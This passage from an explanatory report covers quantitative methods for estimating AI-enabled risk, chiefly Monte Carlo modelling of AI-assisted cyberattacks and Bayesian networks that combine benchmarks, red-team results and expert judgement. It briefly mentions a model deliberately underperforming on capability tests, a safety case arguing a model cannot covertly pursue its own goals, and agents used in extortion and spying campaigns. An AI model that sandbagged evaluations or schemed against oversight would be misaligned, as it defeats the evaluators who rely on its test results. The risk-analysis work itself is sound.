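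The estimated chance of success for each of the nine steps ranges from 50% for running malicious code to 90% for collecting the data. Multiplying the nine estimates gives a 6.4% chance that an attack succeeds. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. The baseline is therefore about 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or $102 million a year.

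The researchers checked this against other data. Their figures imply that the ten groups collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If all affiliates earned at the same rate, the worldwide total would be about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted for 2024. But the records behind the estimate of 350 attempts imply about 35 successes per group each year, while the finished baseline has only 13.

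Some risks have no usable baseline. The risk of an AI system escaping control does not exist without AI, and if nobody currently attempts a certain kind of attack, the baseline number of actors is zero. Analysts cannot express AI's effect on these risks as a multiple of the baseline, so they have to estimate the new level of risk directly.

### How AI changes each factor

Experts then estimate the same factors for attackers who have AI of a given ability. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for the ransomware scenario, and their discussion showed that a lack of technical skill is often not what holds attackers back.

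Some expected AI to bring in new criminals, who could adapt old ransomware code. Others replied that the main barrier is getting accepted as an affiliate. The developers of LockBit, a leading ransomware brand, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. AI could automate the slow work of finding flaws, allowing more attempts, but more attacks would attract more police attention. AI might raise the average chance of success mainly by helping the weaker groups. It could also help criminals find more damaging data to threaten victims with, but the size of a ransom depends largely on what the company can afford and whether its policy allows it to pay.

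The indicators fit some factors better than others. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is built from real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards, and it is fairly close to the step of breaking in through a web application. They used Cybench for ransom negotiations, although they acknowledge that neither benchmark is a good guide to negotiation. They found no suitable benchmark for social engineering, which is central to the phishing scenarios.

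### From single values to a distribution

A single figure such as $162 million doesn't show how uncertain the inputs are. To show this, analysts replace each input with a distribution and run a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws one value at random from each distribution, multiplies the values and records the result, then repeats this many thousands of times. The share of results above a certain amount is the estimated probability of exceeding that amount.

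Suppose the example with AI has these 90% intervals, again invented:

- 10 to 90 attempts a year, centred on 30
- a 3.6% to 32.4% chance of success, centred on 10.8%
- $10 million to $250 million in harm per success, centred on $50 million

Suppose also that each distribution is lognormal, which means that an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. If the factors are independent, the results have a 90% interval from $17 million to $1.5 billion a year, and 9% of them exceed $1 billion. Multiplying the three lowest values together and the three highest together would give a much wider range, from $3.6 million to $7.3 billion, but all three factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once.

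The results are also heavily skewed, with a most likely value of about $25 million, a median of $162 million and a mean of $408 million. Any of the three could be called a "central estimate", so analysts have to specify which one they are reporting. With 100,000 draws, the 9% figure is already accurate to within about 0.2 percentage points. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the inputs, so more draws would not narrow the distribution.

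Murray and colleagues want their method to support claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage". Strictly, their simulation gives the probability that the *expected* annual damage is more than $Y. It includes epistemic uncertainty about the average but leaves out aleatory uncertainty, the random variation from year to year. In the example without AI, the expected damage is $40 million a year. Even if that figure were exactly right, there would be a 44% chance of no successful attack in a given year and a 19% chance of two or more, which would cost at least $100 million. To include this variation, analysts would need a second loop that simulates a year of attacks for every set of parameters, which the researchers mention as a possible extension.

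This distinction matters for a threshold like California's, which concerns a single incident. An expected loss of $162 million a year could come from about three $50 million attacks a year, each far below the state's $1 billion limit, or from one $16 billion attack per century.

Experts can also underestimate the average harm by overlooking rare disasters. If 1 in 100 successful attacks costs $5 billion and the rest cost $50 million, the average is almost $100 million. An expert who pictures a typical attack would miss about half of the expected harm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates such risks, and recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately.

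### Nine kinds of cyberattack

The cyber study applies the method to attackers at every level of skill:

| Attackers | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Amateurs | Phishing that leads to false invoices |
| Individuals or very small groups | Stealing data with purchased passwords; stealing passwords to sell |
| Organised criminal groups | Flooding a company's website with traffic; ransomware against smaller companies; ransomware against large companies |
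| Leading state-backed hackers | Sabotage of a regional electricity supplier; sabotage of a large one |
| The most capable states' top cyber units | Stealing weapons designs from a defence contractor |

The researchers considered two levels of AI. The first, now out of date, was the best available in October 2025, represented by Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on Cybench and the results of an agent using OpenAI's o3 on BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical model that reliably completes every task in both benchmarks.

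Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight, the researchers used language models as simulated experts, which they also tried on the ransomware scenario for comparison. The next table gives some of the simulated experts' estimates for that scenario, showing the most likely value and then the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

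| Factor | Baseline | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that completes every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of breaking in | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% (20–90%) | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
| Expected damage per year | $102 million (by simple multiplication) | $103 million ($8.8 million–$1.75 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

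The range for the AI of October 2025 spans a factor of 200. It also overlaps almost entirely with the range for the stronger AI, so these figures cannot give a precise estimate of how much more dangerous the stronger AI would be.

The first two figures in the bottom row are not comparable, so their closeness does not mean that the AI of October 2025 made no difference. The baseline of $102 million comes from multiplying best guesses, while the $103 million for the AI of October 2025 is the peak of a skewed distribution. Multiplying the most likely values for that AI would give over $200 million.

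Mean risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of October 2025, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. According to the simulated experts, AI could already help with researching victims and writing personalised emails. Risk rose further with the stronger AI. The researchers also compared small and large targets to see whether AI would help criminals attack better-defended organisations. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware, and mixed evidence for electricity suppliers.

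Estimated risk fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall came from how they expressed uncertainty. Their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which can lower the mean even when the best guess rises. For example, a PERT distribution with a minimum of 0, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 100 has a mean of 23. Changing these values to 5, 12 and 25 raises the most likely value but lowers the mean to 13. Analysts could easily mistake the lower mean for evidence that AI reduces the risk.

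No single factor drove the results across all nine scenarios. Attempts per actor did not account for the largest share of the change in any scenario. Among the steps of an attack, AI helped most with breaking in, running malicious code and causing the final damage, although this varied a lot between scenarios. The four factors also contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so measuring one of them perfectly would still leave the total very uncertain.

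For the ransomware scenario, the human experts estimated a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger. The two groups gave similar probabilities for the individual steps and disagreed mainly about quantities such as the number of actors and the damage per attack. The human experts also became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody had yet seen such a model in use. The simulated experts showed no clear pattern like this. If their estimates were also too low in the other scenarios, the study understates the risk there.

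Other assumptions push the estimates up. The researchers assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI's abilities, and they did not model improvements in defence. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think the results can help show which risks to prioritise.

### Factors that move together

The simulation of the invented example treated its factors as independent, but a model that makes attacks easier will probably also attract more attackers. For two uncertain quantities X and Y,

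E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if the two tend to be high together. Multiplying the averages leaves this term out.

Suppose a new AI model is equally likely to be useful or almost useless to criminals. If it is useful, they make 40 attempts a year, each with a 16% chance of success, for an expected 6.4 successes. If not, they make 20 attempts, each with a 4% chance, for an expected 0.8. The overall expected number of successes is the average of the two, 3.6 a year. An analyst who averaged each factor separately would multiply 30 attempts by 10% and get only 3. Drawing the factors independently would also give the worst combination, 40 attempts with a 16% chance of success, a probability of 25% instead of 50%.

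The effect on the upper tail can be greater. If every pair of factors in the earlier simulation had a correlation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the median would still be $162 million, but the mean would rise from $408 million to $981 million. The chance that expected damage exceeds $1 billion would rise from 9% to 17%.

Murray and colleagues account for some of these links by drawing all the factors from the same expert's answers each time and by making all the estimates depend on the AI's benchmark scores. But they do not model the link between the chance of success and the number of actors, although they expect more people to attempt an attack that is more likely to work. Jackson and colleagues note that some simpler models of cyber risk treat all their variables as independent or only weakly related. One remedy is to add a shared cause, such as the attackers' skill, that affects several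 factors. Another is to use a copula, a function that joins separate distributions with a chosen degree of correlation.

Assuming independence can also make the range too wide. In the ransomware baseline, the number of successful attacks is better known than the number of attempts. If the true success rate is higher than 6.4%, the number of attempts is probably lower than 200, and the two errors partly cancel out. A simulation that draws the success rate and the number of attempts independently will include combinations with far more or far fewer successes than were recorded. New attackers may also be less skilled than existing ones, so attempts become more frequent but less likely to succeed.

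When analysts add up scenarios, the expected harms add together whether or not the scenarios are related, but the uncertainty of the total depends on how they are related. If nine equally large and equally uncertain scenarios were independent, the relative uncertainty of the total would be a third of that of each scenario. As with the simulated experts, shared errors do not average out. If testers failed to bring out an AI model's full ability, or if the model deliberately underperformed, all nine estimates would be too low. Murray and colleagues assume that the test results are accurate, but they expect that this possible error, if modelled explicitly, would influence the result more than any other parameter.

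### Scenarios left out of the total

Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios cover only a small part of cyber risk. The ransomware baseline of $20 million in payments is about 2.5% of the ransoms that Chainalysis counted worldwide. They often narrowed a scenario to make it easier to estimate, so it covered less of the overall risk. The scenarios also leave out entirely new kinds of attack, and the calculations within each scenario assign no probability to ways of succeeding that nobody has listed.

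The sum is therefore a lower bound on the total risk if the scenarios do not overlap and the estimates for each one are not too high. The estimates may be too high because the researchers assumed unrestricted access to AI and no improvement in defences.

A lower bound can show that a risk exceeds a threshold but not that it stays below one. If the modeled scenarios add up to $1.2 billion a year and the threshold is $1 billion, adding more scenarios can only increase the excess. If they add up to $300 million, the missing scenarios might add $50 million or $5 billion, so the total could be below or above the threshold.

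This gap matters less when a developer is choosing between safeguards. Suppose one safeguard would cut the modelled risk from $162 million to $90 million a year and another would cut it to $120 million. The first prevents $30 million more harm a year, however much risk the missing scenarios add, as long as neither safeguard affects those scenarios. But a filter that blocks help with ransomware, for example, could push criminals towards fraud that the analysts did not model, or prevent some of that fraud. The percentage reduction also depends on the missing scenarios. Cutting $162 million to $90 million reduces the modelled risk by 44%, but if the true total is $1 billion, the same $72 million cut reduces it by only 7%.

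Murray and colleagues suggest comparing a limited set of scenarios with an overall threshold by first estimating how the scenarios relate to the wider category of risk, then scaling the threshold to match. For example, if the scenarios represent 30% of all harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks, an overall limit of $1 billion becomes $300 million for the modelled part. The scaled limit depends on the 30% figure, which may be harder to estimate than anything in the scenarios. If the true share is 10%, the limit should be $100 million.

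### When an order of magnitude is the better claim

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that for new or very rare events, assessors should choose broad bands of likelihood and severity instead of precise probabilities. Each band typically covers an order of magnitude, such as from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Murray and colleagues describe the result as a ten-level matrix, with severity running from marginal to globally catastrophic. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the AI has the capability, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm.

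If assessors put the first probability between 10% and 100%, the second between 1% and 10%, and the third between 0.1% and 1%, the product lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. As long as each of the three ranges is correct, these limits hold however the errors are related, so the assessors don't have to assume independence or choose the shape of a distribution. However, the resulting range is very wide, covering three bands.

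Reporting a single band can also overstate the precision of an estimate. The 90% interval for ransomware with the AI available in October 2025, from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, overlaps four tenfold bands. Reporting only the band that contains the most likely value, $100 million to $1 billion, would hide most of that uncertainty. Reporting every band that the evidence leaves plausible would be more accurate.

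Bands are also awkward to add up. Ten risks of $20 million a year would each fall in the band from $10 million to $100 million, but they total $200 million, which is in the next band. An assessor who reports only the highest band would miss this. Bands can also hide a change in risk. An increase from $20 million to $80 million stays within one band, while a smaller increase from $90 million to $110 million moves to the next.

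An order-of-magnitude estimate is better than a precise figure when there are few past events to count and experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. It is often enough for a decision if the risk is far from the threshold. For example, a risk between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per year is clearly below a threshold of 1 in 1,000. If the threshold falls inside the estimated range, assessors cannot tell which side the risk is on, and a more precise figure will help only if they have evidence to support it. A full simulation is more useful for comparing two safeguards in the same scenario, because many of the errors affect both results and partly cancel out.

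## How does a Bayesian network combine different kinds of evidence?

A developer assessing a new model may have a benchmark score, a red-team report, intelligence on attackers and the opinions of several experts. These bear on different parts of the same risk, so averaging them would make no sense. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables with probabilities attached, which lets an analyst enter each piece of evidence at the variable it applies to and then recalculate the probabilities of the others. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the method in the 1980s, and people have since used it for medical diagnosis, fault detection and intelligence analysis. In January 2026 Jackson and colleagues proposed using it for AI risk thresholds.

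### Nodes, edges and tables

Each variable is a node with a set of possible states. A node for a dangerous capability, for example, might have the states "present" and "absent". An arrow, or edge, runs from a parent node to a child node whose probabilities depend on the parent's state. The arrows must never form a loop, as Kaikkonen, Parviainen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Bayesian Networks in Environmental Risk Assessment*.

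A node without parents has only a prior probability for each state. Every other node has a conditional probability table. It gives the probability of each of the node's states for every combination of its parents' states. The probability of a complete set of states is the product of one entry from each table:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

In a small example network, the capability node has arrows to three others: the result of a capability test, the result of a red-team exercise, and whether the model contributes to a serious harm within a year. All the numbers are invented.

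| Probability of | If the capability is present | If it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| This state, before any evidence | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A positive capability test | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A positive red-team finding | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Serious harm within a year | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Before any testing, the probability of harm is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 2.8%.

### Updating on new evidence

Suppose the capability test comes out positive. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the capability is present:

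P(present | positive) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.67

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before the test, the odds that the capability is present are 1 to 4. A positive result is eight times as likely if the capability is present as if it is absent, so its likelihood ratio is 8 and the odds become 8 to 4, or 2 to 1. A positive red-team finding has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. If it is independent of the test, it raises the odds to 7 to 1, a probability of 0.875. The probability of harm is then 0.875 × 0.1 + 0.125 × 0.01, or 8.9%.

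Evidence can also lower the estimate. A negative test on its own would have reduced the probability of the capability from 20% to about 5%, and the probability of harm to 1.5%.

In a Bayesian network, the weight of a test result depends on how much its probability differs between unsafe and safe models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) illustrates this with two red-team campaigns that both succeed against 90% of unsafe models. The first also succeeds against 10% of safe models, and the second against 85%. If the first campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. If the second fails, they drop by only a third. Readers therefore can't interpret a developer's reported attack success rate without knowing how often such attacks succeed against both unsafe and safe models.

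Kaur applies the same reasoning to a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts. If the model's failure rate is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, a test without a single failure reduces the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, the same result reduces those odds by less than a quarter. At these lower rates, the test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to change the odds as much as one run of the discriminating campaign.

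Real values for figures like 0.8 and 0.1 are hard to find. A medical laboratory can measure how often a new test is wrong by trying it on patients whose diagnosis is already certain. AI testers rarely know for certain which models have a dangerous capability, so they have to estimate their tests' error rates.

### When one finding repeats another

The 0.875 figure assumes that the red team's errors are independent of the test's errors. But the red team might have rerun the benchmark's prompts and reported the same outputs. Its finding would then match the test whether or not the capability was present, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. The probability that the model has the capability would stay at 0.67, and the probability of harm would be 7.0%. If the threshold were 8% a year, counting the same evidence twice would wrongly put the model above it.

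Real findings usually overlap in part. If there is a 50% chance that the red team's result only repeats what the test already showed, the probability of the capability is 74% and the probability of harm is 7.7%.

The effective number of independent findings follows from the earlier formula for correlated experts. For n findings with correlation ρ, it is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for a panel of nine AI models that graded the same items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for AI agents, warns that the formula does not apply directly when the correlation is unknown. It describes how overlap can arise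 when a single model writes a specification, produces the examples and grades them, because one misunderstanding can then make every assessment favourable.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. They considered whether each body of evidence would be more likely if the claim it supported were true than if it were false, which is the comparison a likelihood ratio expresses. They published only verbal grades rather than numerical ratios, because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence were not independent. They also thought that the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right abilities, which better calculations would not resolve.

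A network can represent overlap between pieces of evidence if the analyst knows where it comes from. When two tests share a set of prompts or a grader, the analyst adds a node for what they share and draws arrows from it to both results. Overlap that nobody notices will still lead to double counting.

### The proposed threshold node

In Jackson and colleagues' proposal, the network ends in a node for the threshold, with states such as low, medium, high and intolerable. Analysts break the wording of the threshold into variables, as in the phishing case, and draw the arrows between them. They fill in the tables from capability tests, red-teaming, threat intelligence, historical records and expert judgement. The initial probabilities describe the current risk, and each new finding changes them. A company could report, for example, that the probability of the "intolerable" state had risen from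 2% to 5% since its last model. Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to start with small or medium-sized networks that cover a few of the most critical thresholds.

A Bayesian network can treat an expert's opinion as equivalent to a number of observations. In the earlier example, the expert's answer became the distribution Beta(5, 7), which is equivalent to seeing four of ten attacks succeed. Suppose investigators later record 30 real attacks, of which six succeeded. Adding these to the imaginary ten gives ten successes in 40 attempts, so the most likely success rate falls from 40% to 25%. With 300 real attacks and 60 successes instead, it would be about 21%, and the expert's opinion would have little effect. But if the analyst had treated that opinion as worth 100 attacks instead of ten, the first 30 real attacks would have lowered the estimate only to 35%. When data are scarce, much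 of the result depends on how much weight the analyst gives the expert.

The proposal describes a method but does not provide a fully quantified threshold. In their later workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues still describe selecting and combining test results, historical data and expert estimates as an open problem. No network published since the proposal appears to calculate the probability that an AI system has crossed a risk threshold.

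The nearest working examples are the nine cyberattack models that Murray and colleagues published a month before the proposal, each built as a Bayesian network. All the estimates depend on a node for the hardest benchmark task the AI can complete. An analyst can set this node to a known score, or spread the probability over several tasks if the AI's ability is uncertain.

These networks have no threshold node. New evidence about an AI model enters only through its benchmark scores, so there is no separate input for a red-team report or a recent incident. Murray and colleagues also point out that their networks have too few parameters to answer some questions, such as how likely one step of an attack is to succeed given that another did.

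Murray and colleagues' work also weakens one of the arguments for the proposal. Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulation typically requires historical data, but Murray and colleagues used both together. Their network sets out how the variables depend on each other, and their simulation carries the experts' uncertainty through to the result. The two methods serve different purposes, and neither makes up for missing data.

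### What each source is good for

| Source | What it is good for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Showing whether a model can do a task under fixed conditions | Tests become too easy, answers leak into training data, and developers can tune models to the test |
| Red-teaming | Finding out whether skilled people can get harmful behaviour from a model despite its safeguards | Results depend on the testers' skill and time, so a failure to find a problem may mean little |
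| Uplift trials | Measuring how much AI improves people's success at a task | Samples are small, the tasks are stand-ins and the models soon go out of date |
| Incident reports | Showing what harm has occurred and how large it was | Victims under-report, estimates of damage vary, and AI's part often goes unrecorded |
| Usage data | Showing what people try to do with a particular model | Each company sees only its own users, and only the misuse it detects |
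| Experts | Estimating quantities that nobody has measured, such as future numbers of attackers | Experts can be overconfident or share the same mistaken assumptions |

These sources inform different nodes, so results that seem to conflict may both be right. OpenAI's o3 did better than most virologists on written questions about laboratory problems, while the trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from AI. If both results were used to measure a single "biological capability" node, one would raise the estimate and the other would lower it. An analyst who uses separate nodes for a model's knowledge and a novice's success in the laboratory can accept both results and examine how the two nodes are linked.

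Usage data and incident reports come closest to real harm, but they usually lack a denominator, such as the total number of attempts. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that Anthropic investigated in 2025. In one, a criminal with little technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand payment. In the other, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. These cases are strong evidence that such attacks are possible, but they cannot be used to estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, because they do not show how many other people tried and failed.

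These records are biased in both directions. Public databases of software flaws typically do not record whether AI helped someone exploit a flaw, which makes AI's role look smaller. Security companies may exaggerate a threat because they sell protection against it. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also expected records of attacks carried out without AI to become harder to find, as attackers adopt AI in ways that outsiders can't see. Trials with recruited volunteers may then be the only way to measure uplift.

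An analyst can include doubts about a source by adding a node for its reliability. In the invented example, suppose there is a 75% chance that the capability test is sound. If it is unsound, it comes out positive half the time whether or not the capability is present. A positive result then has a probability of 0.725 if the capability is present and 0.2 if it is absent. This result raises the probability of the capability from 0.2 to only 0.48, whereas a positive result from a fully trusted test would raise it to 0.67.

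The same result also lowers the probability that the test is sound, from 75% to 59%, because a sound test was less likely than an unsound one to come out positive. If the developer later discovers that the test was unsound, the probability of the capability returns to 20%.

A reliability node also helps with overlapping evidence. Suppose the developer runs two such tests and both come out positive. If each test has its own grader and the graders' faults are unrelated, the probability of the capability is 0.77. If both tests rely on the same grader, so that they are either both sound or both unsound, the probability is 0.66, because a shared grader makes the two positive results weaker evidence.

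### Reasoning backwards and testing changes

An analyst can also use the network to work back from an outcome to its likely causes, as a doctor does with symptoms. In the example, if a serious harm occurred before anyone had tested the model, the probability that the capability was present would rise from 20% to 71%. In a larger network, the analyst could set the threshold node to "intolerable" and see which combinations of attackers, capabilities and weak defences became most likely. The results can help evaluators decide what to watch for, but they include only causes that someone has put in the network.

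Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs matter most. The next table shows how the 8.9% estimate that followed the two independent positive findings changes when one input is varied at a time.

| Change | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| None | 8.9% |
| Halve the prior for the capability, from 0.2 to 0.1 | 7.8% |
| Double the test's false positive rate, from 0.1 to 0.2 | 8.0% |
| Halve the chance of harm if the capability is present, from 0.1 to 0.05 | 4.5% |

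The chance that a capability leads to harm matters far more here than the quality of the test. After two positive findings, another capability test would barely narrow the estimate, and the developer would learn more from evidence on attackers and defences. Jackson and colleagues suggest using this kind of analysis to set intermediate limits on the variables with the greatest effect. Kaikkonen and colleagues note that if the network also includes a monetary value for each outcome, analysts can calculate how much it would be worth to learn the state of a variable before making a decision.

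What-if analysis changes several nodes at once to represent a possible future, such as a more autonomous model combined with better email filters. An analyst can use it to compare safeguards, but must distinguish observing something from causing it. Suppose companies add strong safeguards mainly to models they worry about. Someone who learns that a model has strong safeguards should consider it more likely to be dangerous, even though adding safeguards makes a model safer. Pearl later developed a set of rules, the do-calculus, for predicting the effects of deliberate changes. For a simple intervention, the analyst removes the arrows into the node the company controls and sets its state.

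This works only if the arrows represent causes. *Risk Transmission of Hg/MeHg from Aquatic Environments to Dietary Exposure*, a paper on mercury in food, cautions that arrows mainly represent conditional dependence, and that reading them as causes requires separate evidence about the mechanism. For example, a network based on past phishing attacks might show that AI-written messages succeed more often, but this could be because more skilled criminals adopted AI first. If so, blocking the AI would prevent fewer losses than the network predicted.

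### Learning from ships that run aground

Jackson and colleagues cite ecology, chemical plants and shipping as other fields where analysts have used Bayesian networks with little data. Shipping is a useful comparison because serious accidents are rare for any one ship but frequent enough across a fleet to leave a record.

Vojković, Kuzmanić Skelin and colleagues (2021), in *The Development of a Bayesian Network Framework with Model Validation*, studied how small passenger ships run aground in the Adriatic. They based their network on expert judgement, published the complete model and tested it quantitatively. They used it to rank the factors that contribute to groundings, and applied it to data from two real cases to show how it could be used to explain an accident.

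Models of ship collisions can use more general records. *On the Use of the Hybrid Causal Logic Methodology* describes a model in which human error accounts for about 94% of the probability of an accident. The paper calls this result reasonable because industry estimates put the human share of marine accidents at 75–96%. This check is weak, since any figure in that range would have passed, but a badly wrong model could have failed it. The paper also cites accepted figures that ships on a collision course fail to avoid each other about 1 in 20,000 times when they meet head-on or one overtakes the other, and about 1 in 7,700 times when their paths cross.

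No comparable data exist for AI catastrophes. Nobody has counted how often criminals with access to a dangerous model attempt a mass-casualty attack, or what share of those attempts fail. An AI network could still rank the causes of such an attack, but the ranking would reflect its builders' assumptions, and there would be no accidents to check it against. Jackson and colleagues are right that a network does not require a history of catastrophes. To build one, experts must state which events would have to happen first. Others can then dispute each event, though agreement on the events would not show that the probabilities are correct.

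Smaller AI incidents may partly test a Bayesian network. For example, a network that models phishing could predict how many employees will open a fake message in the next company exercise, and the prediction could be checked against the actual number. An accurate prediction would support the early part of the chain, but the steps from a stolen password to a billion-dollar loss would remain untested.

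### Where the method struggles

The tables can grow quickly as a node gains parents. If a threshold node has four states and six parents with three states each, its table covers 3⁶ = 729 combinations of parent states. Each combination requires three probabilities, since the fourth follows from the others, so experts would have to supply 2,187 numbers for one node. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026) calls it cognitively impractical to get every value from a single expert. Estimating the values from data would require examples of every combination.

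Analysts can reduce the work by grouping the parents. If three parents feed a node for attackers' strength and the other three feed a node for the strength of defences, each with three states, the total falls to 135 numbers. Analysts can also ask experts to fill in only some of the entries. In an Australian study of wild pigs, *Modelling seasonal habitat suitability for wide-ranging species*, 18 experts helped build the network. Software reduced the questions to a set of key combinations and interpolated the rest.

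Both shortcuts can hide interactions, such as the one between a model's cybersecurity knowledge and its network access. If the experts do not consider that combination, interpolation will probably give it a moderate value.

A more basic problem is that a standard network cannot contain loops. When attackers improve their phishing messages, companies improve their filters, and the attackers change their messages again, but the network's arrows cannot run from attack to defence and back. A dynamic Bayesian network avoids this by repeating the nodes for each period, so that attacks in January affect defences in February, which affect attacks in March. *Integrating geometric and causation probability approaches into Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Çelik, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this type of network to predicting ship collisions in real time. For AI, each extra period would require estimates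 of how fast attackers and defenders respond to each other, and there are few data on either.

Sparse data also make the output look more precise than it is. Sahlin, Helle and Perepolkin (2020), in *This Is What We Don't Know*, found possible gaps in how environmental risk assessors treat epistemic uncertainty in Bayesian networks, including uncertainty about parameters and structure. In this section's example, the answer of 8.9% depends on a single figure of 0.1 for the chance that a dangerous capability leads to harm. If that chance could plausibly be anything from 0.02 to 0.5, the probability of harm could range from 1.9% to 44%. Analysts can show this range with a Monte Carlo simulation. If they are also unsure where the arrows belong, they need to compare several networks.

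Someone also has to keep the network up to date. Entering new test scores is easy, but the structure also needs regular review, because a new kind of attack may require new nodes and a saturated benchmark has to be replaced. Participants at the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues worried that the people who build risk models and test AI systems have too few resources to keep up. An outdated network will still produce a probability from a new score, even if attackers now use methods it does not include.

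## How can evidence be combined when one probability claims too much?

A Bayesian network gives one probability for each outcome, even when the evidence fits anything from 2% to 44%, as in the earlier example of a dangerous capability. Analysts can make weaker claims instead, such as an upper limit, a range, or an argument with its doubts listed. They then have to decide how precise a claim their evidence can support.

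### Six levels of precision

*Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) describes six levels, numbered 0 to 5, at which risk analysts treat uncertainty. The table applies them to the earlier invented example, in which criminals with an AI model attempt 30 attacks a year and each success costs the victims $50 million.

| Level | What the analyst states | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hazard exists | Criminals could use the model in attacks |
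| 1 | The worst case | All 30 attempts succeed and cost $1.5 billion |
| 2 | A plausible upper limit | A third of the attempts succeed and cost $500 million |
| 3 | A best estimate | Expected losses are $162 million a year |
| 4 | A risk curve, which gives the probability of exceeding each level of loss | The chance of losing at least $250 million in a year is 36% |
| 5 | A family of risk curves, one for each plausible set of assumptions | That chance is 0.4%, 22% or 98% |

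In the last two rows, the success rate of an attempt could be 3.6%, 10.8% or 32.4%, with weights of 25%, 50% and 25%. At level 5, each curve shows the aleatory uncertainty, or how much losses would vary from year to year at a given success rate. The gaps between the curves show the epistemic uncertainty about which rate is correct. The 36% alone doesn't show that better evidence about the success rate could move it close to zero or close to certainty.

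Developers' capability thresholds mostly correspond to the lowest levels, because they specify a hazard or a severe case without a probability. The cyber models by Murray and colleagues go much further and produce a distribution for expected damage. A full family of curves would also require the second simulation loop, for variation between years.

A higher level takes more work and requires more from the evidence. At level 5 an analyst still has to choose the weights, and nothing in the example justifies 25%, 50% and 25% over other figures. An analyst with no basis for choosing them can report bounds instead.

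### Bounds in place of single values

An interval probability has a lower and an upper bound and makes no claim about which values between them are more likely. Suppose a developer's filter misses 10% of dangerous requests and a separate monitor misses 20%. If they miss requests independently, 2% get past both. But a cleverly disguised request may fool both, and the developer may not know how often that happens. For any two events with probabilities a and b, the probability that both occur lies between

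max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

The share of dangerous requests that get past both safeguards could therefore be anything from 0% to 10%.

With these bounds, analysts don't have to estimate how each pair of factors is related. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model with five parameters has ten such pairs, while one with ten has 45. But the resulting interval may be too wide to use. If the developer could accept 5%, an interval from 0% to 10% would not show whether the safeguards were good enough. To find out, someone would have to test both safeguards on the same requests.

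A probability box applies the same idea to a quantity, such as the cost of an attack. Its two curves give the lowest and highest possible probability that the quantity reaches each amount. Suppose analysts know only that successful attacks cost $50 million on average. At most 5% of them can cost $1 billion or more, because a larger share would push the average above $50 million. By the same reasoning, at most 20% can cost $250 million or more. The lower curve stays at zero, because the analysts don't know that any attack costs that much.

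Analysts could get a much more precise answer by assuming that the costs of successful attacks follow a lognormal distribution. If its 90% interval ran from a fifth of the median to five times the median, only about 1 in 5,000 successful attacks would cost $1 billion or more. That is 1/250 of the 5% upper bound for the same average cost. The extra precision comes from the assumed shape and spread, which analysts cannot check without records of many very large attacks.

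### Evidence that supports a range

Dempster–Shafer theory lets an analyst leave some of the probability unassigned. Suppose a red team reports that an AI model has a dangerous capability, and the analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that the report is reliable. An unreliable report would be no evidence either way, so the analyst assigns a weight of 0.6 to "present" and 0.4 to "present or absent".

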